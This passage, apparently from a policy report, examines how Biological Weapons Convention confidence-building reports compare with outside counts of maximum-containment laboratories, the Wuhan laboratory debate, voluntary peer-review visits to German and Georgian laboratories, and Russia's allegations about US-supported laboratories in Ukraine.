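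Threat assessment now appears in the reports too. The Department of Homeland Security's declared program, which had $108 million in funding in 2013, includes research on "bioagent threat assessment". The department's National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center at Fort Detrick, Maryland, has its own entry, with 151 staff. When the department was setting up the center in 2004, an official said that it would not make microbes more dangerous simply to see what happened, but might have to test a threat if there was validated information that someone else had created it. Foreign readers can now see that the center exists and how much it spends, but not which threats it recreates, if any. BWPP's list of declared programs includes none from the CIA, and readers cannot know whether the agency does no such work or has not reported it.

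BWPP puts the facilities' total funding for 2013 at about $3.3 billion, but its individual figures add up to only about $329 million, so someone seems to have misplaced a decimal point.

A larger gap concerns the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP) gives $61.9 million as the declared funding of the NIH biodefense program in 2011, which matches the combined funding that year of the NIH laboratories in its table of declared facilities. Yet *BioWeapons Monitor 2011* (BWPP, 2011) reports that the NIH institute for infectious diseases had a budget of about $1 billion that year for outside research on biodefense and emerging infections. Much of that money may have gone to research on natural diseases, but the declared figure apparently leaves out NIH's grants to universities and companies. The budget is public,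 so nothing suggests an attempt to hide these grants. Still, a foreign official who read only the CBM report could seriously underestimate how much biodefense research the United States funds.

Since its report covering 2010, the United States has compiled its data with an electronic system. Before that, officials collected entries by email and spent much time checking them for errors, consistency and completeness. The U.S. government says the new system produces a much better report with less work. The system can catch a missing staff number in an entry an agency has submitted, but not a project the agency never entered. The United States also offers to help other countries prepare their reports.

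In a working paper that the United Nations issued in January 2024, the United States agrees with the ISU that the CBMs are not verification. The U.S. State Department also publishes an annual report on whether the United States and other countries have kept their arms control agreements, and the April 2025 edition covers 2024. The report's assessment of the United States is again a government's assessment of itself, and other states have little reason to give it more weight than Russia's denials unless they already trust Washington.

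### What secrecy protects

The main argument for secrecy, which many American security officials made in 2001, is that a list of defensive projects could reveal a country's weaknesses to its enemies. If the military's anthrax vaccine failed against a particular strain in a test, an attacker who read the published result would know which strain to use before anyone had a better vaccine. Detailed research on new threats could also help terrorists directly.

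This is a strong argument for keeping results and methods secret, but a weaker one for hiding the existence of a project. Foreign buyers already knew about the Soviet bomb, by the CIA's own account, and Russian scientists had published their work on the modified strain. The United States could have reported that it was studying old Soviet munitions and testing its vaccine without revealing what it had learned. The argument for secrecy is stronger for Bacchus, because even a short description might have suggested to a terrorist group that a small factory was feasible.

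The restricted version of a CBM report does not solve this problem, because any party to the treaty can read it, including Russia, China and Iran. It can keep an address from thieves, but it is unsuitable for information that a government wants to keep from its rivals.

Tucker proposed that the United States list all its biodefense activities, including classified ones, in its reports but leave out technical details that could help an attacker. Officials would explain why each classified project was necessary and why they could not say more, and any agency that wanted secrecy would have to justify it. A list alone would not convince a determined skeptic, and a government could still omit its most suspicious work. But if a newspaper exposed a listed project, other governments could see that Washington had already acknowledged it.

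Leonard went further and argued that scientists and the public should be able to examine such experiments. He said open work is evidence that a country is acting with a "clean heart". He also warned that when a secret program is discovered, others ignore the lawyers' fine distinctions and choose the harshest interpretation. For projects like the three in 2001, Tucker's proposal seems the better balance, because full openness could reveal a real gap in a country's defenses before the country can close it.

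The argument for secrecy is much weaker for safety failures. The Army published an unclassified account of how Dugway's tests, inspections and managers had failed, so it evidently did not think the information would help an attacker. Regular reports could include similar information about problems that a laboratory has already fixed. But a government has good reason to fix an existing weakness, such as a faulty lock or an unguarded store of pathogens, before telling anyone about it.

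## Maximum-containment laboratories: official lists against outside counts, and the Wuhan case

A maximum-containment laboratory is much harder to hide than a small project like the CIA's germ-bomb replica, which the agency kept secret for years. Two academics have kept a public list of these laboratories since 2021. If a country publishes its CBM reports, anyone can compare the list with Part 1 of Form A in those reports.

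### How Global BioLabs finds laboratories

The list comes from Global BioLabs, a project run by Lentzos of King's College London and Gregory Koblentz, who directs the biodefense graduate program at George Mason University. Two students helped them build the project's interactive map, according to George Mason University's *A New Interactive Map Reveals Where the Deadliest Germs Are Studied* (2021).

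King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023) describes how the project compiles its map of laboratories. The researchers start with laboratories named in earlier studies and read each institution's website for construction dates, publications and current research. They search the scientific literature and the internet to fill gaps, then write to the laboratories to confirm the details. Finally, an international group of experts reviews the data. The project uses WHO's criteria for maximum containment, as Form A does, so the map and the CBM reports should in principle agree on which working laboratories qualify.

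In 2021 the researchers found 59 laboratories in 23 countries, including some still planned or under construction. George Mason University's *Continuing to Track the Labs that Handle the Most Dangerous Pathogens* (2022) reports a total of 67 by September 2022. By the start of 2023 there were 69 in 27 countries, which The Japan Times (2023) compares with 25 about a decade earlier.

Of the 69 laboratories, 51 were operating, three were under construction and 15 were planned, so part of the recent growth is in laboratories that had been announced but not built. Nine countries had announced 12 new laboratories since the pandemic began, including four in India. The 2023 count seems to be the project's latest. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues), a review from September 2026, still cites it. Some of the planned laboratories may have opened since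 2023, and governments may have dropped others.

The map drew more than 30,000 visits in March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine. The rebuilt CBM website took well over a year to get a similar number of page views.

### Why outsiders can count these buildings

BSL-4 laboratories are few and expensive. *High-level biocontainment laboratories* (Zoppè, 2022) reports that one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Australia's animal health laboratory in Geelong, which also has large areas at lower containment levels, cost 200 million Australian dollars in 1985, or about 350 million US dollars today. Running a large facility can easily cost another $10 million a year. Spending this large tends to show up in budgets, building contracts and local newspapers.

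Most owners also have reasons to publicize their laboratories. They need to recruit scientists, publish research and reassure neighbors. Of the 62 laboratories the project could locate, 46 had more than 50,000 people living within two and a half miles. VIDO, a Canadian research institute in Saskatoon, has published a public guide, *Containment Level 4 in Saskatoon* (2026), on what the top containment level means and how such facilities operate safely. Only 13 of the 66 laboratories with known owners were primarily defense laboratories, while 41 were government public health institutions.

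Small laboratories are harder to find. Of the 46 laboratories whose size the researchers knew, 22 had less than 200 square meters of floor space, and a room that size inside a larger institute would not stand out on a satellite image. Zoppè notes that some units fit on trucks, that a few adaptations can sometimes bring a lower-level laboratory up to high containment, and that military or commercial secrecy may hide others. The map is therefore good evidence that the listed laboratories exist, but much weaker evidence that the list is complete.

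Counts of BSL-3 laboratories, one level below maximum containment, are far less reliable than counts of maximum-containment laboratories. Garbuglia and colleagues cite an estimate of 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries, while Zoppè cites one of more than 3,000 in only 86 countries. In *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications*, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, tried to find these laboratories through their scientific papers. This approach misses many diagnostic laboratories because their staff seldom publish.

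Global BioLabs has also located 57 laboratories that describe themselves as "BSL-3+", meaning BSL-3 with extra precautions. Scientists have used such laboratories to reconstruct the 1918 pandemic flu virus and to make dangerous pathogens more virulent or transmissible. No international standard defines the category, and states do not have to declare these laboratories in their CBM reports.

### Declared and counted laboratories

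Global BioLabs recorded whether each of the 27 countries files CBM reports.

| CBM practice | Countries |
|---|---|
| Files a public report | 9 |
| Files a restricted report | 16 |
| Files nothing | 2 |

Twenty-five of the 27 countries with BSL-4 laboratories file reports, compared with about 60 percent of all BWC parties. Most states that file nothing therefore have no BSL-4 laboratory, so low participation leaves a smaller gap in reporting on these laboratories than the overall figure suggests. One of the two non-filers is probably Taiwan, which many international bodies do not admit as a state. But a country that files may still omit a laboratory, and for 16 of these countries only other governments can check.

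Where official entries are public, they can agree well with outside counts. Australia declared four sites for 2011, and Global BioLabs counted four operating laboratories there in 2023. The official entry may also be more informative. Zoppè lists the Geelong laboratory with 100 square meters of BSL-4 space and two BSL-4 animal rooms, one of which can hold six horses. Australia declared more than 445 square meters there. The animal rooms may explain the difference, but a reader with only the outside figure could seriously underestimate the site's size.

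Some laboratories can be expected to appear only on the outside list. The 18 that were planned or under construction in 2023 were not yet working, so governments had no maximum-containment unit to declare for them in Form A. Taiwan's laboratories are also unlikely to appear in any CBM report. Garbuglia and colleagues mention that the SARS virus escaped from a BSL-4 laboratory there.

Kyrgyzstan is a more puzzling case. According to Garbuglia and colleagues, it established a BSL-4 laboratory with Canadian money and technical help, but the country is not among the 27 that Global BioLabs assessed. Either Global BioLabs missed the laboratory, or the laboratory is not really BSL-4. A public CBM report from Kyrgyzstan could show which.

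Outside counts also disagree with one another. Garbuglia and colleagues cite WHO's figure of 43 BSL-4 laboratories worldwide and another study's figure of 110 in 34 countries. The counts differ partly because many facilities contain two or more independent units, which one researcher may count as one laboratory and another as several.

Counts also differ because some include unfinished laboratories. Around 2008, one count found 12 BSL-4 laboratories in the United States, another found 11, and the Government Accountability Office found five. The first included three laboratories under construction and two unconfirmed ones, and the second included four under construction. Without those, both counts come to seven, much closer to the official five.

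Complete and public CBM reports would settle most of these disagreements, and the parties already hold much of the information. A government could compare the restricted reports with the Global BioLabs map in a few days and ask about any missing laboratory. The ISU could do the same if the parties gave it the task.

### What the national scores measure

Global BioLabs also scores each country's rules on biosafety, biosecurity and oversight of dual-use research. Countries earn points for publicly available laws and other binding measures, such as a duty to report accidents or a national list of dangerous pathogens, and for taking part in international groups. The table gives the 2023 results for seven countries.

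| Country | Biosafety (of 20) | Biosecurity (of 18) | Dual-use research (of 10) | Total (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 20 | 17 | 9 | 46 |
| United States | 19 | 18 | 5 | 42 |
| United Kingdom | 18 | 17 | 5 | 40 |
| China | 18 | 15 | 0 | 33 |
| Germany | 19 | 9 | 4 | 32 |
| Russia | 15 | 12 | 0 | 27 |
| India | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 |

Of the 27 countries, 21 scored high on biosafety, 12 on biosecurity and only Canada on dual-use research. The dual-use result matters most for the BWC because it concerns what scientists study as well as how safely they store and handle it. India's low score is also worrying, given its plans to add four BSL-4 laboratories to the two it had.

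These scores add detail to the yes-or-no answers in Form E, but they reflect what governments have written down, and the researchers warn against treating them as a measure of enforcement. The United States received full marks for biosecurity and lost one point on biosafety, although Dugway had shipped live anthrax for more than a decade under American regulations. GAO has compared G20 members' published laboratory rules with American ones but did not examine enforcement either.

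The scores can also be unfair to countries that regulate in other ways. Germany's biosecurity score is lower than Russia's, though few specialists would take this to mean that Germany is actually less secure. The researchers acknowledge that the scores cannot capture stricter rules set by lower levels of government or individual laboratories.

### How the BioWeapons Monitor used the reports

The BioWeapons Monitor started with the official reports and went beyond them. Four civil society groups, from South Africa, Germany, India and Britain, took up the idea in 2008, and the first edition appeared in December 2010. They modeled it on a similar publication on landmines and cluster munitions, which many people treat as the unofficial monitoring system for the treaties banning those weapons.

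For each country, one or two researchers began with the CBM report, added other open sources, and sought information from ministries, research institutes, companies and scientific societies. Each government could comment on the draft before publication. The 2014 edition, the fifth, covered 19 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project. The editors chose countries that led their regions in biotechnology and participated actively in BWC meetings.

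The invitation to comment was sensible because it let governments correct mistakes without a formal accusation. But the Monitor could not compel anyone to answer, and when a government restricted access to its report, researchers lost their best starting point. The work also depended on grants and a few people. Norway and Switzerland paid for the 2014 edition, in which Tim Trevan, an arms control specialist, wrote the chapters on four countries, including China and the United States.

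The Monitor could compare different accounts of a program, and Global BioLabs can establish that a building exists. Neither project can observe what happens inside a laboratory, which is what the dispute over Wuhan has mostly been about.

### What China says it has declared

The Wuhan Institute of Virology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has a BSL-4 laboratory on the outskirts of Wuhan. At 3,000 square meters, it was the largest in the world in 2021, according to an article by Lentzos and Koblentz in SciTechDaily.

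China joined the BWC in 1984. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) states that China has filed a CBM report every year since 1989. Another ministry page gives the starting year as 1988. One page may be counting the year a report covered and the other the year China filed it. NTI's *China Biological Overview* provides outside confirmation for at least one year, citing an ISU record of China's declarations for 2009.

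The ministry says the reports mainly cover outbreaks, laboratories at the highest biosafety level, legislation, biodefense research, publications and vaccine factories. These topics match every current CBM form except Form F, which covers past weapons and defense programs. Because the ministry's list ends with "etc.", the omission doesn't show that China left Form F blank.

The ministry's account does not name the Wuhan laboratory or any biodefense facility. China's public statements therefore do not establish whether it declared the laboratory by name, how it described the work there, or which institutes it counts as part of its biodefense program. It would be surprising if China had left the laboratory out, because Form A clearly covers it and omitting it would have invited suspicion without hiding anything. The Wuhan institute is well known, and the ministry itself publicizes eight workshops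 the institute held between 2017 and 2025 as part of China's efforts to train developing countries in laboratory biosafety.

UNODA notes that every party can read all reports since 1987 on the official website, so a diplomat from any of the other 188 parties could look up China's entry for the laboratory. Publishing the entry would do China little harm, since the basic facts about the laboratory are already known. It would let outsiders see whether China reported any defense ministry funding there.

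The biodefense entry would be more revealing, and China has more reason to keep it private. Chinese officials should at least be able to find the information. The ministry describes a coordinating body for the BWC that includes both the defense ministry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Wuhan institute's parent organization, so the people who compile the report have a channel to both the army and the academy. If the report omits a military project, poor communication between ministries would be a less plausible explanation than in many smaller countries.

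### American allegations and China's answer

In its annual compliance reports, the United States has questioned China's military research. The 2020 report said China had engaged in activities with potential military applications, and the 2021 report dropped the word "potential", according to The Washington Times (2021). The newspaper took the change as a sign of new intelligence, though one deleted word is weak evidence. It suggested that one source might be a Chinese military doctor who had defected to Europe, which would resemble the case of the Soviet defectors.

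The allegation is also vague, because work with a military application can be legal. Article I allows a vaccine that protects soldiers against plague, for example. A detailed biodefense entry could at least let American officials ask specific questions, such as why a military institute they were watching was missing, or why its declared work did not match its scientists' papers.

Talks have not filled the gap. China canceled a meeting with the United States on biological weapons issues, The Washington Times reported.

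China says it has always fulfilled its treaty obligations in earnest. In a joint statement published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China and Russia urged the United States to provide proper information about its military biological activities at home and abroad. They also proposed adding overseas military activities to the CBM forms. This change could cover foreign laboratories that a state only helps fund, which Form A leaves out, but it would not clarify China's military research at home.

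China also supports a verification mechanism, which it calls the most effective way to ensure compliance. A government with something to hide might say the same if it expected the negotiations to fail, so this position is only weak evidence of good faith.

### What a CBM report could have settled about Wuhan

Scientists and governments still disagree about whether the virus that causes COVID-19 first reached people from an infected animal or through a laboratory-related incident. In August 2021 American intelligence agencies were also divided but judged that the virus "was not developed as a biological weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines*.

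An accident in peaceful research would be a serious safety failure, but it would not violate Article I of the BWC. Even a perfect system for checking compliance with the treaty might therefore leave the origin of the pandemic unresolved. The CBMs could help answer only some of the questions people have asked about Wuhan since 2020.

| Question | Relevant part of the forms | What an honest answer would provide |
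|---|---|---|
| Who owns and funds the BSL-4 laboratory? | Form A, Part 1 | The responsible organization and sources of money, including any from the defense ministry |
| What did scientists study at BSL-4? | Form A, Part 1 | A general description and the types of microbe, but no list of samples or experiments |
| Did the institute do biodefense work? | Form A, Part 2 | An entry for the institute, if the program used a substantial share of its resources |
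| What coronavirus research took place at BSL-2 or BSL-3? | None, unless it was part of the biodefense program | Usually nothing |
| Did a member of staff become infected at work? | None in Form A; Form B if an unusual outbreak followed | Possibly a suspected source, but no medical or laboratory records |

The first three answers could have reduced suspicion, particularly about military involvement. If China had denied that the defense ministry funded the laboratory, other governments could have checked the denial against contracts, joint publications and intelligence. But they would still have had to take China's word for anything those sources did not cover.

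The most serious gap concerns lower containment levels. Much of the debate over Wuhan is about coronavirus research that did not need a BSL-4 laboratory. Garbuglia and colleagues list six escapes of the first SARS virus, five of them from BSL-3 laboratories, including four from a single laboratory in China. Countries also handle the same virus at different containment levels. Australia's Brisbane laboratory listed the first SARS virus among the pathogens it handled at maximum containment, so the same kind of research could appear in Australia's CBM report and be absent from China's.

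Global BioLabs gives China no points for oversight of dual-use research, the category that would include rules for risky experiments at these lower levels. That score may be a little harsh, since the scoring mainly rewards binding rules, and in July 2021 Chinese and foreign scientists agreed on the Tianjin Guidelines, a set of voluntary principles for codes of conduct in biology. Voluntary guidelines can influence careful scientists, but outsiders cannot learn from them which experiments a laboratory carried out or whether anyone reviewed those experiments beforehand.

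Even a full answer would have had limited value, because China's report on 2019 was not due until 15 April 2020. By then the pandemic had spread around the world. Health officials trying to trace the first infections needed information within days.

A serious accident can also happen at a site that would not appear on a map of BSL-4 laboratories. In 2019 a veterinary research institute in Lanzhou, in north-western China, had an outbreak of brucellosis, a bacterial disease that people usually catch from livestock. Garbuglia and colleagues link it to expired disinfectant, which allowed the bacteria to spread through the air to staff and the surrounding community. By the end of November 2020, the city's health commission had reported 10,528 cases.

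Outsiders could learn about Lanzhou because thousands of people fell ill and local officials published the number. Anyone trying to determine whether a laboratory accident happened in Wuhan would need to see freezer inventories, experimental notebooks, virus sequences and staff medical records. States don't have to include any of these in a CBM report.

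## Voluntary visits to declared laboratories, and Russia's accusations over Georgia and Ukraine

A few governments have let foreign experts into their laboratories to see what the CBM forms leave out, such as notebooks, strain collections and safety manuals. France proposed these "peer reviews" in 2011, borrowing the idea from an international task force on money laundering whose members assess one another. Six had taken place by 2024, according to *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives*, a study for UNIDIR (Espona, 2024). Supporters stress that the reviews do not replace verification.

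One of the six took place under unusual pressure, after Russia made accusations about a laboratory in Georgia that had American military staff. The Georgian government responded by opening the building to other parties. Four years later, Russia made similar accusations about Ukraine and became the first state to use both of the treaty's complaint procedures.

### Four exercises

| Host | Date | Visitors | Access |
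|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4–6 December 2013 | Experts from nine states, including China, India and the United States | Briefings on biosafety, export controls and training; two civilian laboratories |
| Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands | June–November 2015 | Only one another's experts | Forms A and E of each country's CBM report; five declared facilities |
| Germany | 2–4 August 2016 | 20 state representatives and an independent observer | One military laboratory; two visitors entered the BSL-3 area |
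| Georgia | 14–15 November 2018 | 19 experts from 17 states and three observers | One civilian laboratory, including its US Army unit; four visitors entered the BSL-3 area |

The French exercise was a pilot that dealt more with national rules than with any one laboratory, and France did not ask the participants to check its CBM report. They especially valued the site visits, where they could see how France's controls on dangerous pathogens worked in practice. They disagreed about whether a three-day exercise should cover more subjects or fewer in greater depth, and some said they would prefer a formal verification system.

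Experts from each of the three Benelux countries assessed the other two countries' Forms A and E in writing, met to clarify the entries, and then visited the declared sites to compare the forms with what Espona quotes as the "on-site reality". Most of the reviewers had helped to write their own country's report, so they knew what mistakes officials tend to make. The exercise gave the compilers detailed comments, which few officials get. The experts agreed that biosafety was adequate in all three countries, although approaches to biosecurity differed.

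But the written assessments are not public, so outsiders cannot learn whether the experts found mistakes in the reports. The three countries are also close allies with little reason to suspect one another. The method would reveal more if rivals used it, but they would be much less likely to agree to it.

Two other exercises, in Morocco in 2017 and Kyrgyzstan in 2022, focused mainly on laws and biosafety. Visitors advised Morocco to draw up a list of dangerous materials and create a structure linking its ministries. Such advice can help a host even if no foreign government changes its opinion of it.

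### Inside a German military laboratory

Germany chose a more sensitive site, the Bundeswehr Institute of Microbiology in Munich. The institute's declared laboratory space had not changed since the report covering 2011. Lentzos, who joined the visit as the independent observer, describes it in *Increasing transparency in biodefence* (2016).

The visitors toured about 60 rooms in a converted 1930s barracks. Two storage rooms in the basement were unexpectedly locked, but an escort fetched the keys and the rooms turned out to be ordinary. Four other rooms stayed sealed because of asbestos. Staff had covered the nameplates on the doors to protect personal data. Visitors could read some classified papers, up to the "restricted" level, and glance at laboratory notebooks, but could not copy them or use their own cameras.

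What they saw matched Germany's CBM report, and they learned a good deal that was not in it. The institute kept 2,339 strains that required BSL-3, and its anthrax collection alone had more than 400 strains. The director told them about 18 externally funded posts in addition to the 65 declared staff.

The visit also suggested how the institute could work on Ebola without a BSL-4 laboratory, which its CBM entry does not explain. The institute's mobile laboratory had tested more than 5,800 samples in Guinea during the West African epidemic without cultivating the virus. The institute did not include Ebola or related viruses among the pathogens it said it was handling at BSL-3.

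The visitors also asked for the institute's safety incident report but never received it. They assumed their hosts had forgotten or run out of time, and thought they would have got it if they had insisted. The CBM forms also omit accidents, so the report was one of the most useful documents they could have obtained. They also noticed that one senior employee both led research projects and was responsible for safety and security, which they considered a potential conflict of interest.

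The schedule allowed an hour for the final assessment. One expert pointed out that the types of pathogen in the building could be misused, and others replied that they had seen no sign of work on a weapon or a way to deliver one. The team leader wanted to avoid the phrase "full compliance" because they had not seen everything, but they still wrote in their summary of "reassurance that all activities are within the permitted" purposes of Article I. The leader's caution was better justified than the word "all", since one team saw only four or five scientists at work on its main tour during the two-day visit, which fell in the holiday season.

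### The Lugar Center

The Richard Lugar Center for Public Health Research in Tbilisi, Georgia, opened in 2013. It diagnoses diseases and monitors natural sources of anthrax, tularemia and other infections. It was built under an American program to reduce the danger from the former Soviet Union's weapons and pathogens, and Georgia now owns and runs it. A unit of the US military's Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, which does medical research, rents space there. In 2018, nine American military personnel worked in the building.

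In autumn 2018 the Russian general Igor Kirillov said that illegal experiments at the center had killed more than 73 people in 2015 and 2016, according to Agenda.ge's *International experts explore the activities of Lugar Center*. The head of Georgia's disease control agency called the allegations "unimaginable falsehoods and slander". Russia also told the OSCE, a European security organization, that officials in Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, suspected the center was linked to African swine fever, cattle deaths and a mass poisoning. Russia said that people from these regions had no opportunity to visit "this closed military facility".

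By then Georgia had invited all BWC parties to visit. Any expert willing to follow the safety rules could apply for one of about 20 places, and Germany paid travel costs for those who asked. Georgia and Germany's *Building Confidence through Transparency* (2018) lists the 17 states that took part, which included Cameroon, Iraq and the United States but not Russia.

Georgia had declared the center in its CBM reports. The visitors received the center's entry from the 2017 report, which gave its floor areas, staff, contractors, funding and publication policy. They found that the laboratory size, staff numbers, scientific disciplines and types of pathogen were consistent with what Georgia had declared and what it had told them.

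They could also examine why the center was using less BSL-3 space than the builders had planned. *Transparency visit to the Lugar Center, Georgia* (Lentzos, 2018) reports that some of the remaining space had failed certification and would have needed reconstruction, and that staff used the rest for BSL-2 work. An analyst who compared the original plans with the CBM entry could have concluded that Georgia was hiding part of a high-containment laboratory.

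The visitors saw all the BSL-2 laboratories, the incinerator, the warehouses and the roof. They also entered the American unit's laboratory and offices, where staff described studies of fevers, drug-resistant bacteria, mosquitoes and ticks. The staff said they did no classified work. Four experts spent three hours in the BSL-3 laboratory. The team wrote that it had "observed nothing that was inconsistent with prophylactic, protective and other peaceful purposes".

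The visit provides good evidence about the center in November 2018 but much weaker evidence about the deaths alleged in 2015 and 2016. The visitors took no samples, and the documents they list include manuals, training records and committee minutes but no medical records of the people said to have died. Their rules also let the hosts suggest changes to the summary for accuracy or to protect national interests, although Georgia and Germany state that the hosts did not help draft it.

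The visit was politically sensitive. Georgia invited journalists to the opening briefing, and more than a dozen came, including at least one Russian television crew. The deputy foreign minister called the visit a "tool to counter false media propaganda". When the hosts asked for questions, the visitors stayed silent, and many of the officials among them could not have spoken freely in front of the cameras. Although the visitors had no real disagreements about the content of their 11-paragraph report, they later spent nearly three hours on it because they knew how governments would use it.

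Russia, China, the United States, Britain and Sweden commented when the results came before a BWC meeting that December. Speakers said the lack of a robust method could lead to politically motivated conclusions, and debated whether visitors should take samples. Lentzos, by contrast, thought that formal interviews, written questions and checks of map coordinates made an invited visit too much like an inspection in appearance. She is probably right about visits meant as a friendly exchange of good practice. But when a laboratory faces a specific accusation, undecided governments have more reason to trust a visit that resembles an inspection.

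### The host's control over a visit

The main objection to peer reviews is that the host decides what to show and largely decides who sees it. Iran has warned of "a false sense of assurance", and Cuba doubts that a completely voluntary measure can assess how well a state carries out the treaty. One government told researchers at Johns Hopkins University that the assurance is "largely illusory". Espona also cites a diplomatic note in which Russia complained that one exercise created "an illusion of legitimacy and transparency". The note is dated 10 October 2018, so if it concerned the Lugar Center, Russia had dismissed the visit five weeks before it took place.

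The complaint about who was invited applies to the Benelux exercise but is weaker for Germany and Georgia, which invited every party to the convention. Experts from 43 states have taken part in the six exercises, but none from Russia, Iran or Cuba. China, which wants voluntary measures to support a legally binding protocol rather than delay one, sent experts to the exercises in France and Morocco.

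The objection about the site is much stronger. Germany gave around two months' notice and Georgia nearly four. A government with an illegal program could use that time to clean up, as Soviet institutes did before the 1991 visits, or it could invite the visitors to a different building. A successful visit can show that a declaration about one site was accurate at the time, but not that the country has declared all its sites.

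The host's choice of laboratory matters less when the accuser has already named one. Georgia opened the Lugar laboratory, which Russia had named in its accusations, so it was not using a harmless laboratory to distract attention from a suspicious one. That makes the visit more persuasive than most. Voluntary visits may be most useful for answering a specific public accusation, provided that the accuser is willing to come or the audience includes undecided states.

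The benefits may also fade. Espona found it unclear how often hosts acted on the weaknesses that visitors identified, since few of the exercises included any way to follow up, though Morocco held a seminar a year later to plan how to carry out the recommendations. In August 2025, according to a United Nations (2025) transcript, Germany and Switzerland still wanted the parties to endorse such exercises as a complement to CBM reports. A group of states had proposed similar wording in 2016, but it did not appear in that year's final document.

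### The Article V meeting on Ukraine

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian officials repeated and expanded their claims about American-supported laboratories, alleging that the United States was funding a network of biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. They compiled a dossier of more than 300 pages and took the claims to the UN Security Council three times between March and May, according to SIPRI (2023).

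Much of the material concerned the kind of American support for public health laboratories that had built the Lugar Center. Russia cited a 2005 agreement between the US Defense Department and Ukraine's health ministry, which showed cooperation that nobody denied. It also cited an American patent for a drone that would release infected mosquitoes, but the patent did not show that anyone had built the drone, in Ukraine or anywhere else.

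*Russia Calls Meeting of Biological Weapons Convention* (Quinn, 2022) reports that Russia formally requested a consultative meeting under Article V on 29 June 2022. It was the second such meeting in the treaty's history, after the one Cuba requested in 1997. The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022) points out that the new case was very different, because Russia and the United States are both permanent members of the Security Council and depositaries, meaning governments that formally look after the treaty.

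György Molnár, a Hungarian ambassador, opened the meeting in Geneva on 26 August. *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges* (Quinn, 2022) reports that the main discussions took place in private from 5 to 9 September, with 89 parties present. Russia, the United States and Ukraine gave presentations. State Department spokesman Ned Price said afterward that the American delegation had "effectively exposed Russia's disinformation tactics" and described the laboratory work as peaceful cooperation.

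Price was speaking for one of the accused governments, but most of the states that took a position agreed with him. No other state formally accused the United States or Ukraine, and eight gave Russia limited support, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia's alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters*. More than 40 rejected the claims, and perhaps three dozen delegations did neither.

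The final report of the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting (2022), which the parties adopted by consensus, states that "no consensus was reached" on the outcome.

The CBM reports could do little to resolve Russia's accusations over Ukraine. In Georgia, the visitors had a detailed entry to check, but a Ukrainian laboratory needed its own entry in Form A only if it had maximum containment or devoted a substantial share of its resources to biodefense. The United States did not have to declare foreign laboratories that it only helped to fund. Russia complained in 2025 that states with military biological activities abroad leave them out of their CBM reports. Even if this is true of the United States, its reports may have been complete under the existing rules.

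### The Security Council vote

In October 2022 Russia became the first state to lodge a complaint with the Security Council under Article VI, according to UNODA. It asked the Council to investigate "military biological activities in Ukraine".

When the Council voted on 2 November, only China joined Russia in supporting the investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs at least nine votes in favor, so this one would have failed even if no state had a veto. Lentzos writes in *Biological weapon allegations* that the members did not find Russia's evidence convincing. This is a fair reading, although some of those who abstained may simply have wanted to stay out of a quarrel between great powers.

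Russia also wanted the BWC Review Conference in late 2022 to call for further investigation of its claims, according to the Arms Control Association's *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*. The UN General Assembly's annual resolution on the treaty mentioned the Article V meeting in neutral terms, as SIPRI notes.

Nobody has published convincing evidence of weapons work at the Ukrainian laboratories. But neither the Article V meeting nor the Security Council could reach a finding on the matter that every party would accept. The meeting worked by consensus, so the accuser and the accused could each block a conclusion. It had no investigators and heard only the governments' presentations. The Council could have ordered an investigation, but its members would first have had to decide whether the evidence justified one, and four of its five permanent members were parties to the dispute or allies of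 one.

A visit like the one to the Lugar laboratory in Tbilisi would have been very hard to arrange in Ukraine while it was under attack. It would probably not have satisfied Russia, since the Tbilisi visit had not ended the accusations about Georgia. But experts with an agreed mandate could have examined the buildings and records that Russia named, and given undecided states better evidence than the two sides' opposing presentations.

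### Russia's proposed form on military activity abroad

Russia has also proposed adding a section to Form A of the CBMs on military medical and biological activities that states carry out on the territory of other countries. According to CBW Events, it circulated a working paper on this in December 2024, after promoting the idea for some time, and in August 2026 was still pressing for the proposal to be considered.

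Russia made a reasonable argument for transparency at the August 2025 meeting, saying that military work abroad is a particular risk and that the lack of information makes other states' behavior harder to predict. The Lugar Center shows the gap in the reporting requirements. American soldiers worked there, in a foreign laboratory below BSL-4, and other governments could learn about the center from the forms only because Georgia chose to declare it in detail. If Georgia had decided that a public health laboratory did not belong in the biodefense section, the center might not have been named in Form A.

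Several experts whom Shearer and colleagues interviewed in 2023 and 2024 nevertheless considered the proposal politically motivated and feared that it could stigmatize international health cooperation. The proposal came after Russia had failed to prove its accusations and closely matches them, which supports the first concern. The United States also says that Russia has never disclosed its own defense ministry's sites in its CBM reports, which would weaken its standing to propose a form on other countries' military laboratories.

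The German institute in Munich illustrates the second concern. In 2016 it had partners in more than 20 countries, including Ukraine and Russia, and its mobile laboratory in Guinea had helped to treat Ebola patients by testing their blood. Because the staff were military, Germany would probably have to report this work under the new heading, although the same tests done by a civilian agency would not have to be reported there. A poor country might refuse useful help if accepting it meant appearing on a list of foreign military biological activities.

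But a sponsor's motives don't settle whether a proposal is a good idea. A fairer version would cover all government-funded laboratory work abroad with dangerous pathogens, whichever ministry pays for it. The donor and the host would each report the project, and readers could compare the entries. For example, the United States would report its Army unit in Tbilisi, and Georgia would report hosting it. A mismatch would usually be a clerical error, but other governments could ask about the specific discrepancy. The form would add work for hosts that already struggle with their reports, so it should probably be optional for them at first.

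### When information feeds suspicion

Even a fair reporting form would give accusers more to quote. In Tbilisi, the hosts listed projects on plague bacteria in rodents and coronaviruses in bats. A public health official would see ordinary research on local diseases, but someone already convinced that the building is a weapons laboratory would see a list of possible weapons. The US Army's presence as a tenant would add to that suspicion.

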